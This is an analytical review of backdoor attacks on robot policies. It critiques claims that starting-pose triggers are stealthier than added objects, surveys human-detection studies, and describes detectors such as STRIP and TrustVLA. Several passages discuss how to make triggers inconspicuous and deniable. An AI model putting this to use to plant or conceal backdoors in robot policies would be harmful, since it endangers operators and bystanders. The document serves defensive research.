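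Some triggers are harder to classify. Suppose someone scatters small stones where a legged robot will walk, so close to its feet that it feels them but its camera doesn't capture them. *StepTrigger* shows that readings from a robot's feet can carry a trigger, so a backdoor that responds to stones is at least conceivable. The stones would be an added-object trigger based on what changes in the room, but a robot-state trigger based on what changes in the data. Software that checks camera images would miss them, but a person who looked down could pick them up. The backdoor could also activate without stones if rough ground produced the same readings.

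A trigger could also be the absence of an object, such as a mug that always stands on the sorting bench. Taking the mug away adds nothing to the scene, but it visibly changes the room and somebody has to do it. A program that searches the image for unfamiliar objects would find none, but one that compares the bench with yesterday's picture could flag the missing mug. A shadow is even harder to classify, because somebody standing outside the camera's view could cast one across the bench and change the image without putting any object in it.

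Knowing that a trigger adds no object therefore doesn't help an observer much in deciding where to look. The table lists what each kind of trigger changes in the room, who could see it, and where it would appear in the robot's data. The row on stones is hypothetical, and the other rows come from published work.

| Trigger | What changes in the room | Who could see it | Which data channel records it |
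|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern drawn into the image file (*BadVLA*) | Nothing | Anyone viewing the altered images, but not a bystander | Camera images, from the point of tampering onwards |
| Printed floor patch (Huang and colleagues) | A flat sheet appears on the floor | Anyone in the room; anyone viewing the robot's camera feed | Camera images, but hardly the LiDAR |
| Blue cube (Li and colleagues) | A foreign object appears | Anyone at the table or viewing the feed | Camera images; the instruction log records the word that goes with it |
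| Box of cookies (*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack*) | An ordinary object appears | Anyone at the table or viewing the feed | Camera images |
| Balloon or football (Ni and colleagues) | An ordinary object enters the street | Passengers and passers-by | The car's camera images |
| Yoga ball, painting or door (He and colleagues) | Nothing, if it was there already | Anyone in the house | Camera images |
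| Cup with its lid on, open drawer (An and colleagues) | An object already there changes state | Anyone in the room; anyone viewing a feed that covers the object | Camera images |
| Watch or plaid shirt (An and colleagues) | A person comes into view | Anyone in the room or viewing the feed | Camera images |
| Stones underfoot | Small objects appear on the floor | A bystander who looks down | Foot-contact readings; camera images only if the stones are in frame |
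| Starting pose (Guo and colleagues) | The arm rests in a different position | Anyone at the bench | Joint readings; camera images if the arm is in frame |
| The robot's own past commands (earlier work that *StepTrigger* describes) | Nothing apart from the robot's movements | Anyone can see the movements, but not the commands | The command log |

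## The argument that added objects give an attack away

In January 2026, Guo and colleagues described State Backdoor, an attack triggered by a robot arm's starting pose. The trigger needs no external object, and they say this makes it "substantially more inconspicuous" than triggers that work through the camera. Their tests focused far more on whether the trigger works than on whether anyone would notice it.

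### The attack and the argument

In the tampered recordings, the arm starts from a slightly altered pose and makes the reverse of the movements that would complete the task. A computer search chooses the altered pose by scoring each candidate on whether it causes failure, whether the policy still works from a normal start, and how far the candidate is from the normal pose, which is the only one of the three criteria that concerns stealth.

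Guo and colleagues tested the attack on the SO-101, a cheap 3D-printed arm with six joints. The arm had to put a block in a container, open a drawer, press a button, fit a peg into a hole and push a tennis ball. For each task, they trained three VLA models (SmolVLA, π0 and OpenVLA) and two smaller policies (ACT and Diffusion Policy). Across the 25 combinations, attack success ranged from 89.5% to 98.3%. Clean success was at most 3.7 percentage points below that of an untampered policy.

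For comparison, they ran the visual attacks from *BadVLA*, which uses pixel blocks, mugs and sticks as triggers, and *TrojanRobot* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which uses a compact disc.

The argument for stealth has four steps, although Guo and colleagues don't number them:

1. A trigger that works through the camera needs an added object.
2. People or monitoring systems notice added objects.
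3. They do not notice a small shift in the arm's starting pose.
4. A pose trigger is therefore stealthier than a visual one.

The conclusion follows if steps 2 and 3 are true of the same observer. Either step could be true of one observer and false of another, so the evidence for the two steps matters more than the argument's logic.

### What they offered as evidence of stealth

The main evidence is a set of pictures from Guo and colleagues, which show scenes containing visual triggers next to a scene with the altered pose. The objects are much easier to pick out than the pose. But someone reading a paper about backdoors already knows that one of the pictures contains a trigger, while a person at the bench doesn't know this and also sees a great many normal starts. We can't use the pictures to estimate how often that person would raise the alarm, with or without the trigger.

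Another pair of pictures shows one pose chosen with a limit on its distance from normal and one chosen without it. Guo and colleagues say that without the limit, the change can be excessive and the pose unnatural. They therefore concede that a large enough shift would be noticeable, so step 3 depends on how large the shift was.

They measure that distance by squaring the change at each joint and adding up the squares:

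‖t‖² = t₁² + t₂² + … + t₆²

Here t₁ to t₆ are the changes at the six joints. A shift of 3 degrees at one joint and 4 degrees at another scores 9 + 16 = 25, the same as a shift of 5 degrees at a single joint.

This score is a rough stand-in for what a person would see, because movements with the same score can differ in size. On an arm with a 40-centimetre reach, turning the base by 5 degrees and bending the wrist by 5 degrees both score 25. The turn moves the gripper about 3.5 centimetres, but the bend, 10 centimetres from the fingertips, moves them less than 1 centimetre.

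The search also applies its penalty only above a threshold, so the penalty doesn't shrink shifts that are already below it. This doesn't fit well with the paper's description of its triggers as minimal. Guo and colleagues report neither the threshold nor the size of any shift in degrees, so a reader can't tell whether the arm was off by half a degree or fifteen.

The penalty also measures distance from a single normal pose, so it does not account for how much normal starting poses vary at a given bench, which determines whether a shift stands out. A survey of the field, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), overstates what the formula does when it describes the penalty as keeping the trigger "close to the benign state distribution".

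Guo and colleagues also compare attacks in a table of ticks and crosses, in which *TrojanRobot* gets a cross for stealth. Wang and colleagues had given the same attack full marks for "physical-world stealthiness" in their own table, because its triggers are common objects. Neither rating is based on a detection rate. Guo and colleagues neither asked anyone to watch the arm nor ran a program that looks for triggers.

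### Three defences that never look at the pose

The paper does test the attack against three defences, and it's easy to mistake these for tests of detection.

Image compression is meant to remove the trigger along with fine detail in the camera frames. With image quality cut to 50%, the pose attack still succeeded 86% of the time, and the robot's normal performance dropped sharply. Semantic Shield, which steers a model's visual attention towards meaningful parts of the image, lowered average attack success from 90.0% to 89.7%. Guo and colleagues explain that both defences have little effect because they work on visual features, while the trigger is carried by the joint readings.

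Fine-pruning is meant to remove a backdoor by removing neurons from the network. When Guo and colleagues pruned up to 10% of the network, the attack success rate stayed above 90%.

None of these methods inspects the starting pose or flags an attack. The results are evidence that the backdoor is robust, at least against defences the researchers borrowed from image models because they knew of none built for robots. The results don't show a difference between pose triggers and added objects, since *BadVLA* reports that its visible triggers also survived image compression.

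Another experiment in the paper comes closer to testing detection. Guo and colleagues propose that a dataset's owner could plant a pose trigger in it as a watermark, to prove later that somebody had trained a model on the data. The owner would start the robot in a series of candidate poses and rank them by how strongly the model responds. The true pose ranked first in 97.3% of cases on average, and in the top ten in 99.7%. A tester can therefore expose the backdoor easily if the list of candidates includes the right pose, but a suspicious buyer wouldn't have such a list. Even if each of the six joints had only ten distinguishable settings, there would be a million poses to try.

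### Reliability is a separate claim

The pose trigger also works more often, which gives Guo and colleagues another reason to prefer it. The difference is large on the real arm. The table gives attack success averaged over all tasks and models, and for one of the harder cases, pushing a tennis ball with SmolVLA. The simulated tasks come from LIBERO, a standard set of tests for robot arms.

| Attack | Real arm, average | Tennis ball, SmolVLA | LIBERO simulation, average |
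|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pose | 94% | 90.2% | 82% |
| *BadVLA* | 67% | 54.4% | 82% |
| Wang and colleagues | 56% | 35.8% | 79% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to changes in lighting and viewpoint, which affect visual triggers but not joint readings. The simulation results fit this explanation: images vary much less there, and the three attacks perform almost equally well.

A trigger's success rate doesn't show whether anyone would notice it, since a mug is just as visible when it fails to set off the backdoor as when it works. A higher success rate can indirectly help an attacker stay hidden, because they need fewer attempts and so fewer people get a chance to see something odd. One success takes 2.8 attempts on average at a rate of 35.8%, and 1.1 at 90.2%.

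The gap may also be narrower than it looks, because the visual attacks may not have worked as well as they can. On LIBERO, *BadVLA* reports that its OpenVLA policies failed in at least 95% of triggered rollouts, but Guo and colleagues got only 80.5–88.5% when they ran the attack on OpenVLA. Wang and colleagues designed their attack for robots in which separate programs plan the task, locate the objects and move the arm, and they hid the backdoor in a vision model they added to that chain. The policies in the comparison have no such chain, and Guo and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the attack.

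A more serious problem is that an untampered policy may also fail when the arm starts in an unusual pose. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the starting joint positions for ten untampered models in *LIBERO-Plus*. Success rates fell from 97.1% to 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT, a refined version of OpenVLA, and from 94.2% to 6.6% for π0. The shifts ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, or roughly 6 to 29 degrees if the unit is radians, as it usually is in such simulators. *RoboSeed* (2026) still found a drop, from 96.75% success on the standard tasks to 60.77% with changed starting poses.

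Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful when the task fails, but they don't report how often an untampered policy fails from the triggered pose. Some of their successes could therefore be failures that would have happened without a backdoor. This is much less of a problem with a mug, which lowered an untampered policy's success rate by at most 3.4 points in *BadVLA*'s LIBERO tests. The comparison therefore favours the pose trigger, by an amount that depends on how far the pose was shifted. Both the reliability figures and the claim of stealth look better if the shift was tiny, because an untampered policy would probably have coped, and worse if it was 20 degrees.

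It's also unclear what Guo and colleagues counted as a successful attack. On LIBERO's longest tasks, the backdoored ACT policy failed 51.7% of its attempts without the trigger, yet its attack success rate with the trigger was 45.7%. If both figures are plain failure rates, the trigger would have made the arm slightly more reliable. Guo and colleagues may have discounted ordinary failures in some way they don't describe, or the backdoor may have had no effect in this case.

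The results for OpenVLA are also puzzling. *OpenVLA* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, lists joint readings among the inputs left for future work. Guo and colleagues nevertheless report attack success of 92.1–95.4% for OpenVLA on the real arm, and they don't say how the pose reached the model. Syeda and Elmahallawy had the same problem and solved it by writing the pose into the text instruction. Guo and colleagues may have modified the model, or it may have learned to recognise the pose from camera images of the arm. If it did, the trigger is visual and the point about lighting no longer applies.

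### Where the premises are weak

Step 1 is false as a general statement. An and colleagues use the state of an existing object as a trigger, such as an open drawer, which the camera can see without anything being added to the scene. Their paper came out three months after State Backdoor, so Guo and colleagues could hardly have answered it, and they write only that visual triggers "often" introduce noticeable artifacts. The narrower claim that the two visual attacks they tested put something new in the picture is easier to defend, but then the conclusion covers only attacks of that sort and leaves open whether a pose is harder to notice than an open drawer. Guo and colleagues could still say that the model has to recognise a drawer through a camera in changing light, which is again a point about reliability.

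Several other research groups contradict step 2. Zhang and colleagues chose ordinary workshop objects and call them "inconspicuous but effective triggers". Li and colleagues wanted their object to appear naturally in the scene to preserve stealth, and Wang and colleagues argue that common objects suit robots whose job is to handle objects. Zhang and colleagues support their view by comparing pictures of the robot at work with and without the trigger. Guo and colleagues use the same kind of evidence to argue that objects are conspicuous, so pictures chosen by an attack's designers can apparently support either view.

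Step 2 is plausible for triggers like the example Guo and colleagues give, a coloured object that plainly doesn't belong. It is much less plausible for a screwdriver on a workbench. Nobody in this dispute tested either case on people.

Researchers also tend to judge the kinds of trigger they didn't choose to be more conspicuous. An and colleagues reject trigger words because an attacker "cannot easily inject" them into a user's instruction without detection, and use visual triggers instead. *StepTrigger* argues for foot contact as a trigger on the grounds that defences monitoring the camera would miss it. Each argument may be right about the observer its authors had in mind.

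Step 3 seems plausible for a casual bystander, who has no reason to remember where an elbow joint was yesterday. It is less plausible for a technician who sees the arm return to the same rest position fifty times a day. The fragility that Fei and colleagues measured also gives careful users a reason to check the starting pose, since a poor start can spoil the task even with a policy that has no backdoor. Guo and colleagues address these objections only with a penalty that keeps the shift small, and without a figure in degrees, it's hard to judge whether the penalty is enough.

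Whether step 3 holds for a monitoring system depends on what data the system receives. Guo and colleagues write that people or monitoring systems easily perceive visual triggers, which may be true of software that checks camera images. A monitor of joint readings registers the robot's pose but not the mug, so steps 2 and 3 are both doubtful in that case, and the mug could well be the stealthier trigger. Guo and colleagues seem to accept that monitoring the robot's state needs study, because their plans for future work include methods for finding malicious behaviour tied to that state.

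Even if all three premises held, the conclusion would cover only the trigger. The attack also makes the arm misbehave visibly. In the tennis task, the backdoored arm leaves the ball almost where it was. An observer may well miss a slightly raised elbow but still see the robot fail nine times out of ten. Syeda and Elmahallawy's later check on the robot's actions flagged nearly every triggered case, although they fed the altered pose into the data and did not set it on a real arm.

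### Who sets the pose

Someone has to put the arm in the triggered pose, which looks like a serious drawback for the attacker. Guo and colleagues assume that a maintenance technician does this. They answer the objection that this requires access to the robot by arguing that placing an object in front of it requires access too.

The answer is partly right, since someone has to put the mug on the bench. But a visitor or a cleaner can do that in a second. Setting several joints to particular angles takes longer, and the attacker needs either to handle the arm or to have permission to send it commands. A robot that moves itself to a fixed rest position before each task would also undo the attacker's joint settings, but it would leave the mug in place. Some visual triggers, such as the passer-by's plaid shirt, need no access on the day of the attack.

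A technician with that much access could also sabotage the robot without a backdoor, for instance by miscalibrating a joint. The backdoor mainly offers deniability. Leaving an arm in a slightly unusual position is not suspicious in itself, and the failure that follows looks like the model's fault. The pose also leaves nothing on the bench and at most a line in the robot's log. With the mug, somebody has to come back for it or leave it as evidence.

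## Whether people notice a trigger

The case for pose triggers assumes that a person at the bench would react to a mug but not to a slightly raised elbow. To catch an attack by its trigger, the person usually has to notice the trigger, suspect that something is wrong, and act in time, for example by stopping the arm.

To stop an attack deliberately, a person must notice the trigger, become suspicious, and act on the suspicion. Someone may not notice a mug that serves as a trigger, or may assume that a colleague left it there. A technician may find the position of the robot's elbow odd but start the robot anyway. Suppose 40% of people notice a trigger, a quarter of those become suspicious, and half of the suspicious ones act. Then only 5% of people stop the attack. People can also stop an attack without suspecting anything, for example by taking the mug to the sink.

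### Why people miss things in plain view

People busy with a task often miss a large, clearly visible object they did not expect. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* traces it to an experiment by Neisser and Becklen, who showed viewers three transparent videos laid over one another. Two showed people passing basketballs, and the third showed a woman with an umbrella walking across the screen. Of the viewers counting one team's passes, 79% missed her.

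In 1999, Simons and Chabris reused the idea with two teams of three, one in white shirts and one in black. While people counted one team's passes, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game. Overall, 46% of the people counting missed the woman or the gorilla. *Attention-Setting and Human Mental Function* describes one version in which only 42% noticed the gorilla, and adds that nearly everybody notices it when they have nothing to count.

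The effect also appears with very simple displays. When Mack and Rock asked people which arm of a small cross was longer, an average of 25% failed to notice a black square that appeared next to it. The kind of object matters too. *Are Familiar Objects More Likely to Be Noticed in an Inattentional Blindness Task?* (Ding, Simons and colleagues, 2024) found that people noticed a simple drawing of a face more often when upright than when inverted or scrambled.

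People who say they saw nothing may still have perceived something. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, people who reported seeing no unexpected object could still guess some of its features, such as its position, better than chance. Some of them may have had a vague impression that they didn't trust enough to mention.

Change blindness is a related failure, in which people look straight at something and miss that it has changed. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) alternated two versions of a photograph with a brief blank screen between them. People often needed many alternations to find a large difference, but saw it almost at once when the blank was removed. In a street experiment by Simons and Levin (1998), a stranger asked pedestrians for directions. During each conversation, two people carried a door between the stranger and the pedestrian, and a different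 person took the stranger's place behind it. Eight of the 15 pedestrians did not notice the switch.

The arm is always in the scene, so a raised elbow changes only its position between yesterday's view and today's. A mug that appears while the operator is at lunch is also a change between two views. The experiments therefore give reason to expect people to miss both triggers, but they don't show which one people would miss more often.

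### How far this applies to robot operators

Expertise does little to stop people from missing an unexpected object. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) inserted a picture of a gorilla into lung scans, and 20 of 24 radiologists searching for nodules missed it. Similarly, an operator counting sorted blocks could plausibly miss a mug placed in the scene as a trigger.

However, conditions at a robot's bench differ from those in the gorilla experiment. A mug used as a trigger may stay in view all day, whereas the gorilla crossed the scene in seconds. Inattentional blindness also depends on a demanding task, and many operators have little to do while the arm works. An operator in charge of six arms at once is more like the people in the experiment, who were counting passes.

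*Inattentional blindness in medicine* points out that people who expect something unusual set aside some attention to look for it, so an experiment that alerts its participants no longer measures inattentional blindness. A company that warned its staff about backdoors would have the same effect on them. The laboratory figures therefore can't be used to estimate how many operators would miss a trigger, but they do show that people can miss an object in plain view.

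### Separating sensitivity from readiness to complain

Detection and false-alarm rates both rise when people become readier to call things suspicious. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates this readiness from people's ability to tell triggered scenes from normal ones. It assumes that every scene arouses some level of suspicion, and that a person speaks up when the level passes their own threshold. The levels follow one bell curve for normal scenes and another of the same width for triggered scenes. The sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

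d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

Suppose people look at 50 pictures of the sorting bench with the trigger and 50 without it. They call 30 of the triggered scenes suspicious (60%) and 10 of the normal ones (20%). Then

d′ = z(60%) − z(20%) ≈ 0.25 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.1

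A d′ of zero means people can't tell triggered scenes from normal ones. With a d′ of 1.1, someone who saw one of each side by side would pick the triggered scene about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

By this measure, the nervous supervisor with rates of 90% and 88% scores only 0.1, while the calmer one with rates of 30% and 2% scores 1.5. Small samples make the score very uncertain. With 50 scenes of each kind, a score of 1.1 has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.5.

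### An umbrella that attracts drones

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, asked people about an umbrella used to attack drones that follow and film a person. A pattern printed on the umbrella makes the drone's tracking software mistake a small part of it for the whole person. The drone flies closer to make up for the apparent distance, until somebody can catch it or it crashes. This is an attack on a running system, not a backdoor, because nobody has tampered with the software. But like an added-object trigger, the umbrella is an ordinary object that anyone nearby can see.

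The researchers surveyed 200 people in the United States. Participants watched a video of someone holding an umbrella in a crowd on a day without rain, then compared the attack umbrella with eight from shops.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Did you notice a person holding an umbrella in the video? | 116 did not; 65 did but paid little attention; 19 paid special attention |
| Is it abnormal to use an umbrella when it isn't raining? | 158 said no |
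| Which umbrella is the most eye-catching? | About 13% chose the attack umbrella, which tied for third place |
| Which umbrella is the most suspicious? | 10 chose the attack umbrella |
| Could someone use it for something illegal? | 3 thought so of the attack umbrella |

The answers show that people can notice a trigger without suspecting it. In the video, 84 people noticed the umbrella used in the attack, but only 19 gave it much thought.

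The study gives weaker support to Xie and colleagues' conclusion that 95% of participants did not find their umbrella suspicious. Participants were asked which umbrella was the most suspicious, so the count leaves out anyone who ranked the attack umbrella second. The main text reports that 5.9% chose the attack umbrella (the appendix says 5%) and that 26.7% said none of the umbrellas was suspicious. If everyone else chose one umbrella, about two-thirds of participants picked a harmless one from a shop, evidently because they had been asked to look for something suspicious.

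Xie and colleagues also don't say whether the umbrella in the video carried the attack pattern, so the first answer may apply to umbrellas in general. They didn't ask what anyone would do about a suspicious umbrella. The pilot is best placed to save the drone, and would see the umbrella on a screen, from above, with the umbrella pointed straight at the camera.

### Two studies of backdoored image models

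Two earlier studies, both from 2023, tested whether people could spot the triggers of actual backdoors, though in image models rather than robots. In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues used software to insert everyday objects into photographs as triggers, such as a harness on a dog. They showed 40 people ten photographs with an inserted harness and ten in which the dog really wore one, and asked which had been tampered with. They ran the same kind of test on older attacks, using ordinary photographs for comparison. They explained each attack to the participants beforehand.

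The table shows four of the attacks, with the d′ that follows from the published percentages.

| Change to the photograph | Tampered photographs flagged | Genuine photographs flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted harness | 41.5% | 44.0% | −0.1 |
| Slight warping of the whole image | 57.7% | 28.5% | 0.8 |
| Faint hidden pattern | 66.3% | 34.8% | 0.8 |
| Second picture blended in | 98.0% | 1.8% | 4.2 |

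People could not tell inserted harnesses from real ones. They were better at detecting the warping and the hidden pattern, even though both were meant to be invisible. A visible object may therefore be harder to identify as tampering than a barely visible change.

However, participants in the harness test could all see the harness and judged only whether it was genuine. The test's result is useful to somebody inspecting training photographs for fakes, but a genuine harness also works as a trigger. The backdoor succeeded on 61–68% of 100 photographs of real harnesses, even with the smallest share of tampered training images. The equivalent test at the sorting bench would be whether anyone can tell the attacker's mug from a colleague's, and it would be surprising if they could.

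In *Sneaky Spikes*, Abad, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) tested triggers in recordings from event cameras, which capture changes in brightness at each pixel instead of complete pictures. They showed 25 people sets of four images from recordings of hand gestures and asked which one had been tampered with. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

On average, people found a stationary square 50.6% of the time, a moving square 73.3% of the time, and a square whose position and colour the software had chosen 84% of the time. Results varied widely around these averages because a square was much harder to find in a busy part of the image. Only 4% of people found a faint pattern that the software generated separately for each recording, but 96% found it at ten times the strength. The 4% is one person out of 25, while guessing alone should have given about six correct answers. Perhaps one of the clean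 images looked odd and people chose it instead.

These triggers exist only in the data, so the results apply to someone viewing recordings, not to a bystander. About half the answers missed a stationary square, even though the participants knew that one in four images had been tampered with and the squares covered up to a tenth of the image.

### What robot backdoor papers offer instead

There seems to be no published study in which people looked for the trigger of a backdoored robot policy. The papers support their claims about human observers with pictures (Guo and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues) or with the authors' own judgement. An and colleagues reason that triggers such as an upside-down cup would not change what a person takes the robot's task to be. That may well be true, but a person who understands the task can still notice the upside-down cup and find it odd.

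*BadVLA* comes closest to treating visibility as a variable. It tested pixel patches covering 1%, 5% and 10% of the image. Larger patches worked better, but "at the cost of visual detectability", according to the paper. The experiment measured only the attack success rate and the clean success rate at each size, so the idea that people see larger patches more easily is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

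It's less clear that the assumption matters over this range of sizes. In a square picture displayed 30 centimetres wide on a screen, a square patch that fills 1% of the area is 3 centimetres wide, and one that fills 10% is about 9.5 centimetres wide. Anyone who looked at the screen could see either one. Whether they would look or care may depend more on their task than on the size of the patch. A physical object's share of the image also changes with its distance from the camera, while a bystander sees the object itself.

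*FlipVLA* (2026), which plants a backdoor by flipping bits in a model's stored values, also tests the size of its trigger. The trigger, a red mug, still worked 81% of the time at half its normal size, but the paper calls the normal size a better balance between effectiveness and stealth. Its evidence on stealth consists of robot success rates with the trigger, without it, and with other objects. With a red mug in view, the robot completed at most 1.85% of its tasks, compared with 64.85–99.10% for mugs of other colours. These rates measure how selectively the backdoor responds, not whether a person would notice a red mug.

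### Why image-similarity scores don't settle the matter

Researchers who want a number for visibility without recruiting participants often compare the altered image with the original. The simplest score is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses it in decibels. For pixels with brightness from 0 to 255,

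PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means that the images are more alike. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + a)(2σ₁₂ + b) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + a)(σ₁² + σ₂² + b))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ measures how closely their patterns of light and dark match. The constants a and b prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over all windows.

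These scores make sense for a faint pattern spread across an image, but much less sense for an added object such as a mug. With a faint pattern, the original image is available for comparison, and weakening the pattern raises the score and generally makes the pattern harder for people to see.

If a mug fills 2% of a picture and changes each pixel there by 100 levels, the MSE is 0.02 × 100² = 200, which gives a PSNR of about 25 decibels. Brightening the entire picture by 14 levels, as a brighter lamp might, gives almost the same score. Moving a mug that was already there to the other end of the bench changes about twice as many pixels as adding a new one, so it scores worse than the attack. SSIM has a similar problem. The average stays close to 0.98 even if the windows containing the mug score zero, because the other 98% of the picture still matches.

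A pose shift can also score poorly if the arm fills much of the picture, because even a small rotation moves the arm's edges. By this measure, a raised elbow could be less stealthy than an added mug. But a person at the bench has no original to compare the scene with. They judge it by what they expect to find there, which the formulas don't account for.

SSIM can be misleading even for patterns in image data. Abad and colleagues report that SSIM scores broadly agreed with their participants' judgments. But they also show a stationary square and a faint pattern that have similar scores, even though the square is obvious and the pattern is indistinguishable from the clean image. They conclude that their kind of data needs better measures.

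Recent work on robots still uses similar scores in place of human observers. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) designed natural-looking printed patches that disrupt an untampered VLA model, and supported their claim of stealth with six image measures, including SSIM. In *DMT-Attack*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that strong visual contrast makes an attack easier for an observer to notice. They tested this with a measure of image similarity and an automatic detector. Both studies show that, by software measures, one printed pattern looks more like ordinary image content than another, but neither shows how often a person would fail to notice the pattern.

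### A fair test of a mug and a pose

A fair comparison between an added object, such as a mug, and a shift in the robot's starting pose would use triggers that work equally well. Otherwise, a researcher could make either trigger look stealthier by choosing a smaller object or a smaller shift. Attack success should count only failures beyond those of an untampered policy in the same scene, since an unusual starting pose can cause failures by itself. Testing several mugs and several pose shifts would be better still, because nobody knows what size of pose shift is equivalent to a given mug.

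The normal scenes need as much care as the triggered ones, because which trigger stands out could depend on what people usually see at the bench. The objects and starting poses should vary as they do at a real site, and both triggers should be tested with the same variation.

A study should randomly assign participants to one of the two triggers and keep the view, lighting, viewing time and workload the same for both. The two groups should also have equal experience with the robot, since a newcomer would recognize a mug but couldn't tell whether the robot's pose was unusual. The recording should stop before the arm misbehaves, or participants will be judging the failure along with the trigger. A separate test could show the complete rollout.

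Researchers should first ask participants whether anything seemed unusual, without mentioning an attack, then whether it was suspicious, and finally what they would do about it. These questions prompt people to look for triggers, so each person can give only one unwarned answer, and detecting a difference of half a unit in d′ would take several hundred people. A study with warned participants needs fewer people because each can judge many scenes, but it measures how well they search for a trigger, not whether they would notice one during ordinary work.

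## Automated checks on camera images and model internals

Researchers have used camera images and the policy's internal values to look for triggers in three ways: they disturb the image and see whether the output changes, they find and paint out the part of the image that controls the policy, or they learn what the policy's normal internal activity looks like. These checks work from normal cases and need no example of the trigger. But each assumes that a trigger affects the model in a particular way, and an ordinary object used as a trigger doesn't always do so.

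### Disturbing the image and watching the output

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, built a check for image classifiers on the idea that a trigger overrides everything else in the picture. Their example is a backdoored model that reads handwritten digits and answers 7 whenever a small square appears in the bottom right-hand corner. STRIP checks an incoming image in four steps:

1. It makes many copies of the image, usually 100.
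2. It blends each copy with a different clean image, such as a 3 or a 5.
3. It runs the model on all the blends.
4. It measures how uncertain the model is about them, and flags the image if the uncertainty is too low.

When STRIP blends a 3 into a clean image of an 8, the model's prediction becomes uncertain. If the 8 has the trigger square in its corner, the model still classifies it as a 7 with high confidence, whatever image STRIP blends in.

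The measure of uncertainty is entropy. For one blend, it is

H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the probability that the model gives to digit i. A model that hesitates equally between two digits has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that puts 99% on one digit and 1% on another has an entropy of about 0.08. STRIP averages the entropy over all the blends. Strictly, this average shows how unsure the model is about each blend, not whether its answers agree with one another, though the two usually go together.

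The user sets the threshold from clean images, for instance at the entropy that only 1% of them fall below. At that setting, STRIP detected 98.15% of attacks that used the small square and every attack in the four other combinations of trigger and dataset. It also detected a cartoon pattern spread across the whole picture and 99.9% of attacks with a trigger so transparent that people could hardly see it. STRIP's success therefore depends much less on how visible the trigger is to people than on how strongly the trigger controls the output.

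Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP can miss triggers that work only on certain kinds of image, because blending in other images may then change the answer. Robots raise a similar problem, because a backdoored policy need not give the same output each time. Its output is a movement that depends on where the arm and the objects are. For example, an arm heading for a box moves left from one position and right from another.

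In recent studies outside robotics, STRIP detected patch triggers far better than other triggers. *IDEA* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer screens, reports that STRIP flagged 93.7% of steps with a patch trigger, at a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, but at most 16.9% of steps with any other trigger. In *HalluProbe* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, STRIP's accuracy was about 90% for a patch backdoor and 48–56% for a colour-based one, where guessing would score 50%. On robot data, Syeda and Elmahallawy found that STRIP missed the starting-pose trigger on both of their datasets and caught *BadVLA*'s patch on one.

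### Painting out the part of the image that controls the policy

*Februus* (2019) describes an early defense for image classifiers, which removes a suspicious region of the image and fills the gap with plausible content. A trigger covering more than a quarter of the image made the repaired version harder to classify, although the method still blocked the attack. According to the paper, people would easily notice such a large trigger in a real scene. If so, enlarging a trigger to hinder the repair also makes it more obvious to anyone nearby.

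*TrustVLA*, from July 2026, applies the same idea to robots, but first checks whether anything is wrong. The policy divides the camera image into a 16 × 16 grid of small squares, each of which it represents as a set of numbers called a token. At every layer of the network, TrustVLA estimates how much evidence the model has gathered at each token and converts it into an uncertainty:

uncertainty = V / (E + 2V)

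Here E is the total evidence and V is the size of the model's output vocabulary. Suppose one part of the scene has E = V and another has E = 3V. Their uncertainties are 0.33 and 0.20. If a trigger multiplies the evidence everywhere by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.08 and 0.03, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05. TrustVLA combines this flattening with two other signs, an unusual build-up of evidence and an unusual spread of uncertainty in the first layer. It flags the frame if the combined score exceeds a threshold set from clean rollouts.

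TrustVLA then looks for the part of the image that caused the abnormal score. Each layer gives every token a weight, called attention, when it combines information from across the image. TrustVLA selects tokens that receive much more attention in the later layers than in the network as a whole and groups them into compact regions, each covering at most 6% of the image. It masks each region in turn and recalculates the score. If masking a region returns the score to normal, TrustVLA paints over that region to match its surroundings and gives the repaired image to the policy.

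In tests, TrustVLA flagged 1,989 of 2,000 rollouts attacked with *BadVLA* and all 2,000 attacked with the backdoor that Zhou, Wei and colleagues designed to survive fine-tuning. It flagged none of the 2,000 normal rollouts in either test. Repairing the images cut average attack success from 100% to 7.0% and 2.2%, respectively. Compressing the images or adding noise to them left it at 100%.

In a smaller test, a backdoored policy received images with a harmless patch, either white in the top left-hand corner or grey in the centre. The robot completed all 40 rollouts, and TrustVLA flagged none of them. TrustVLA therefore seems not to flag objects that don't activate the backdoor, even conspicuous ones. This helps to keep false alarms down, since new objects in a scene are usually harmless.

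Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, describe a similar method called Bera. They found that the early layers of a backdoored policy attend to much the same parts of the image with and without the trigger, while the later layers turn from the task to the trigger. Bera compares each token's final values, b, with those from successful clean attempts:

s = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)

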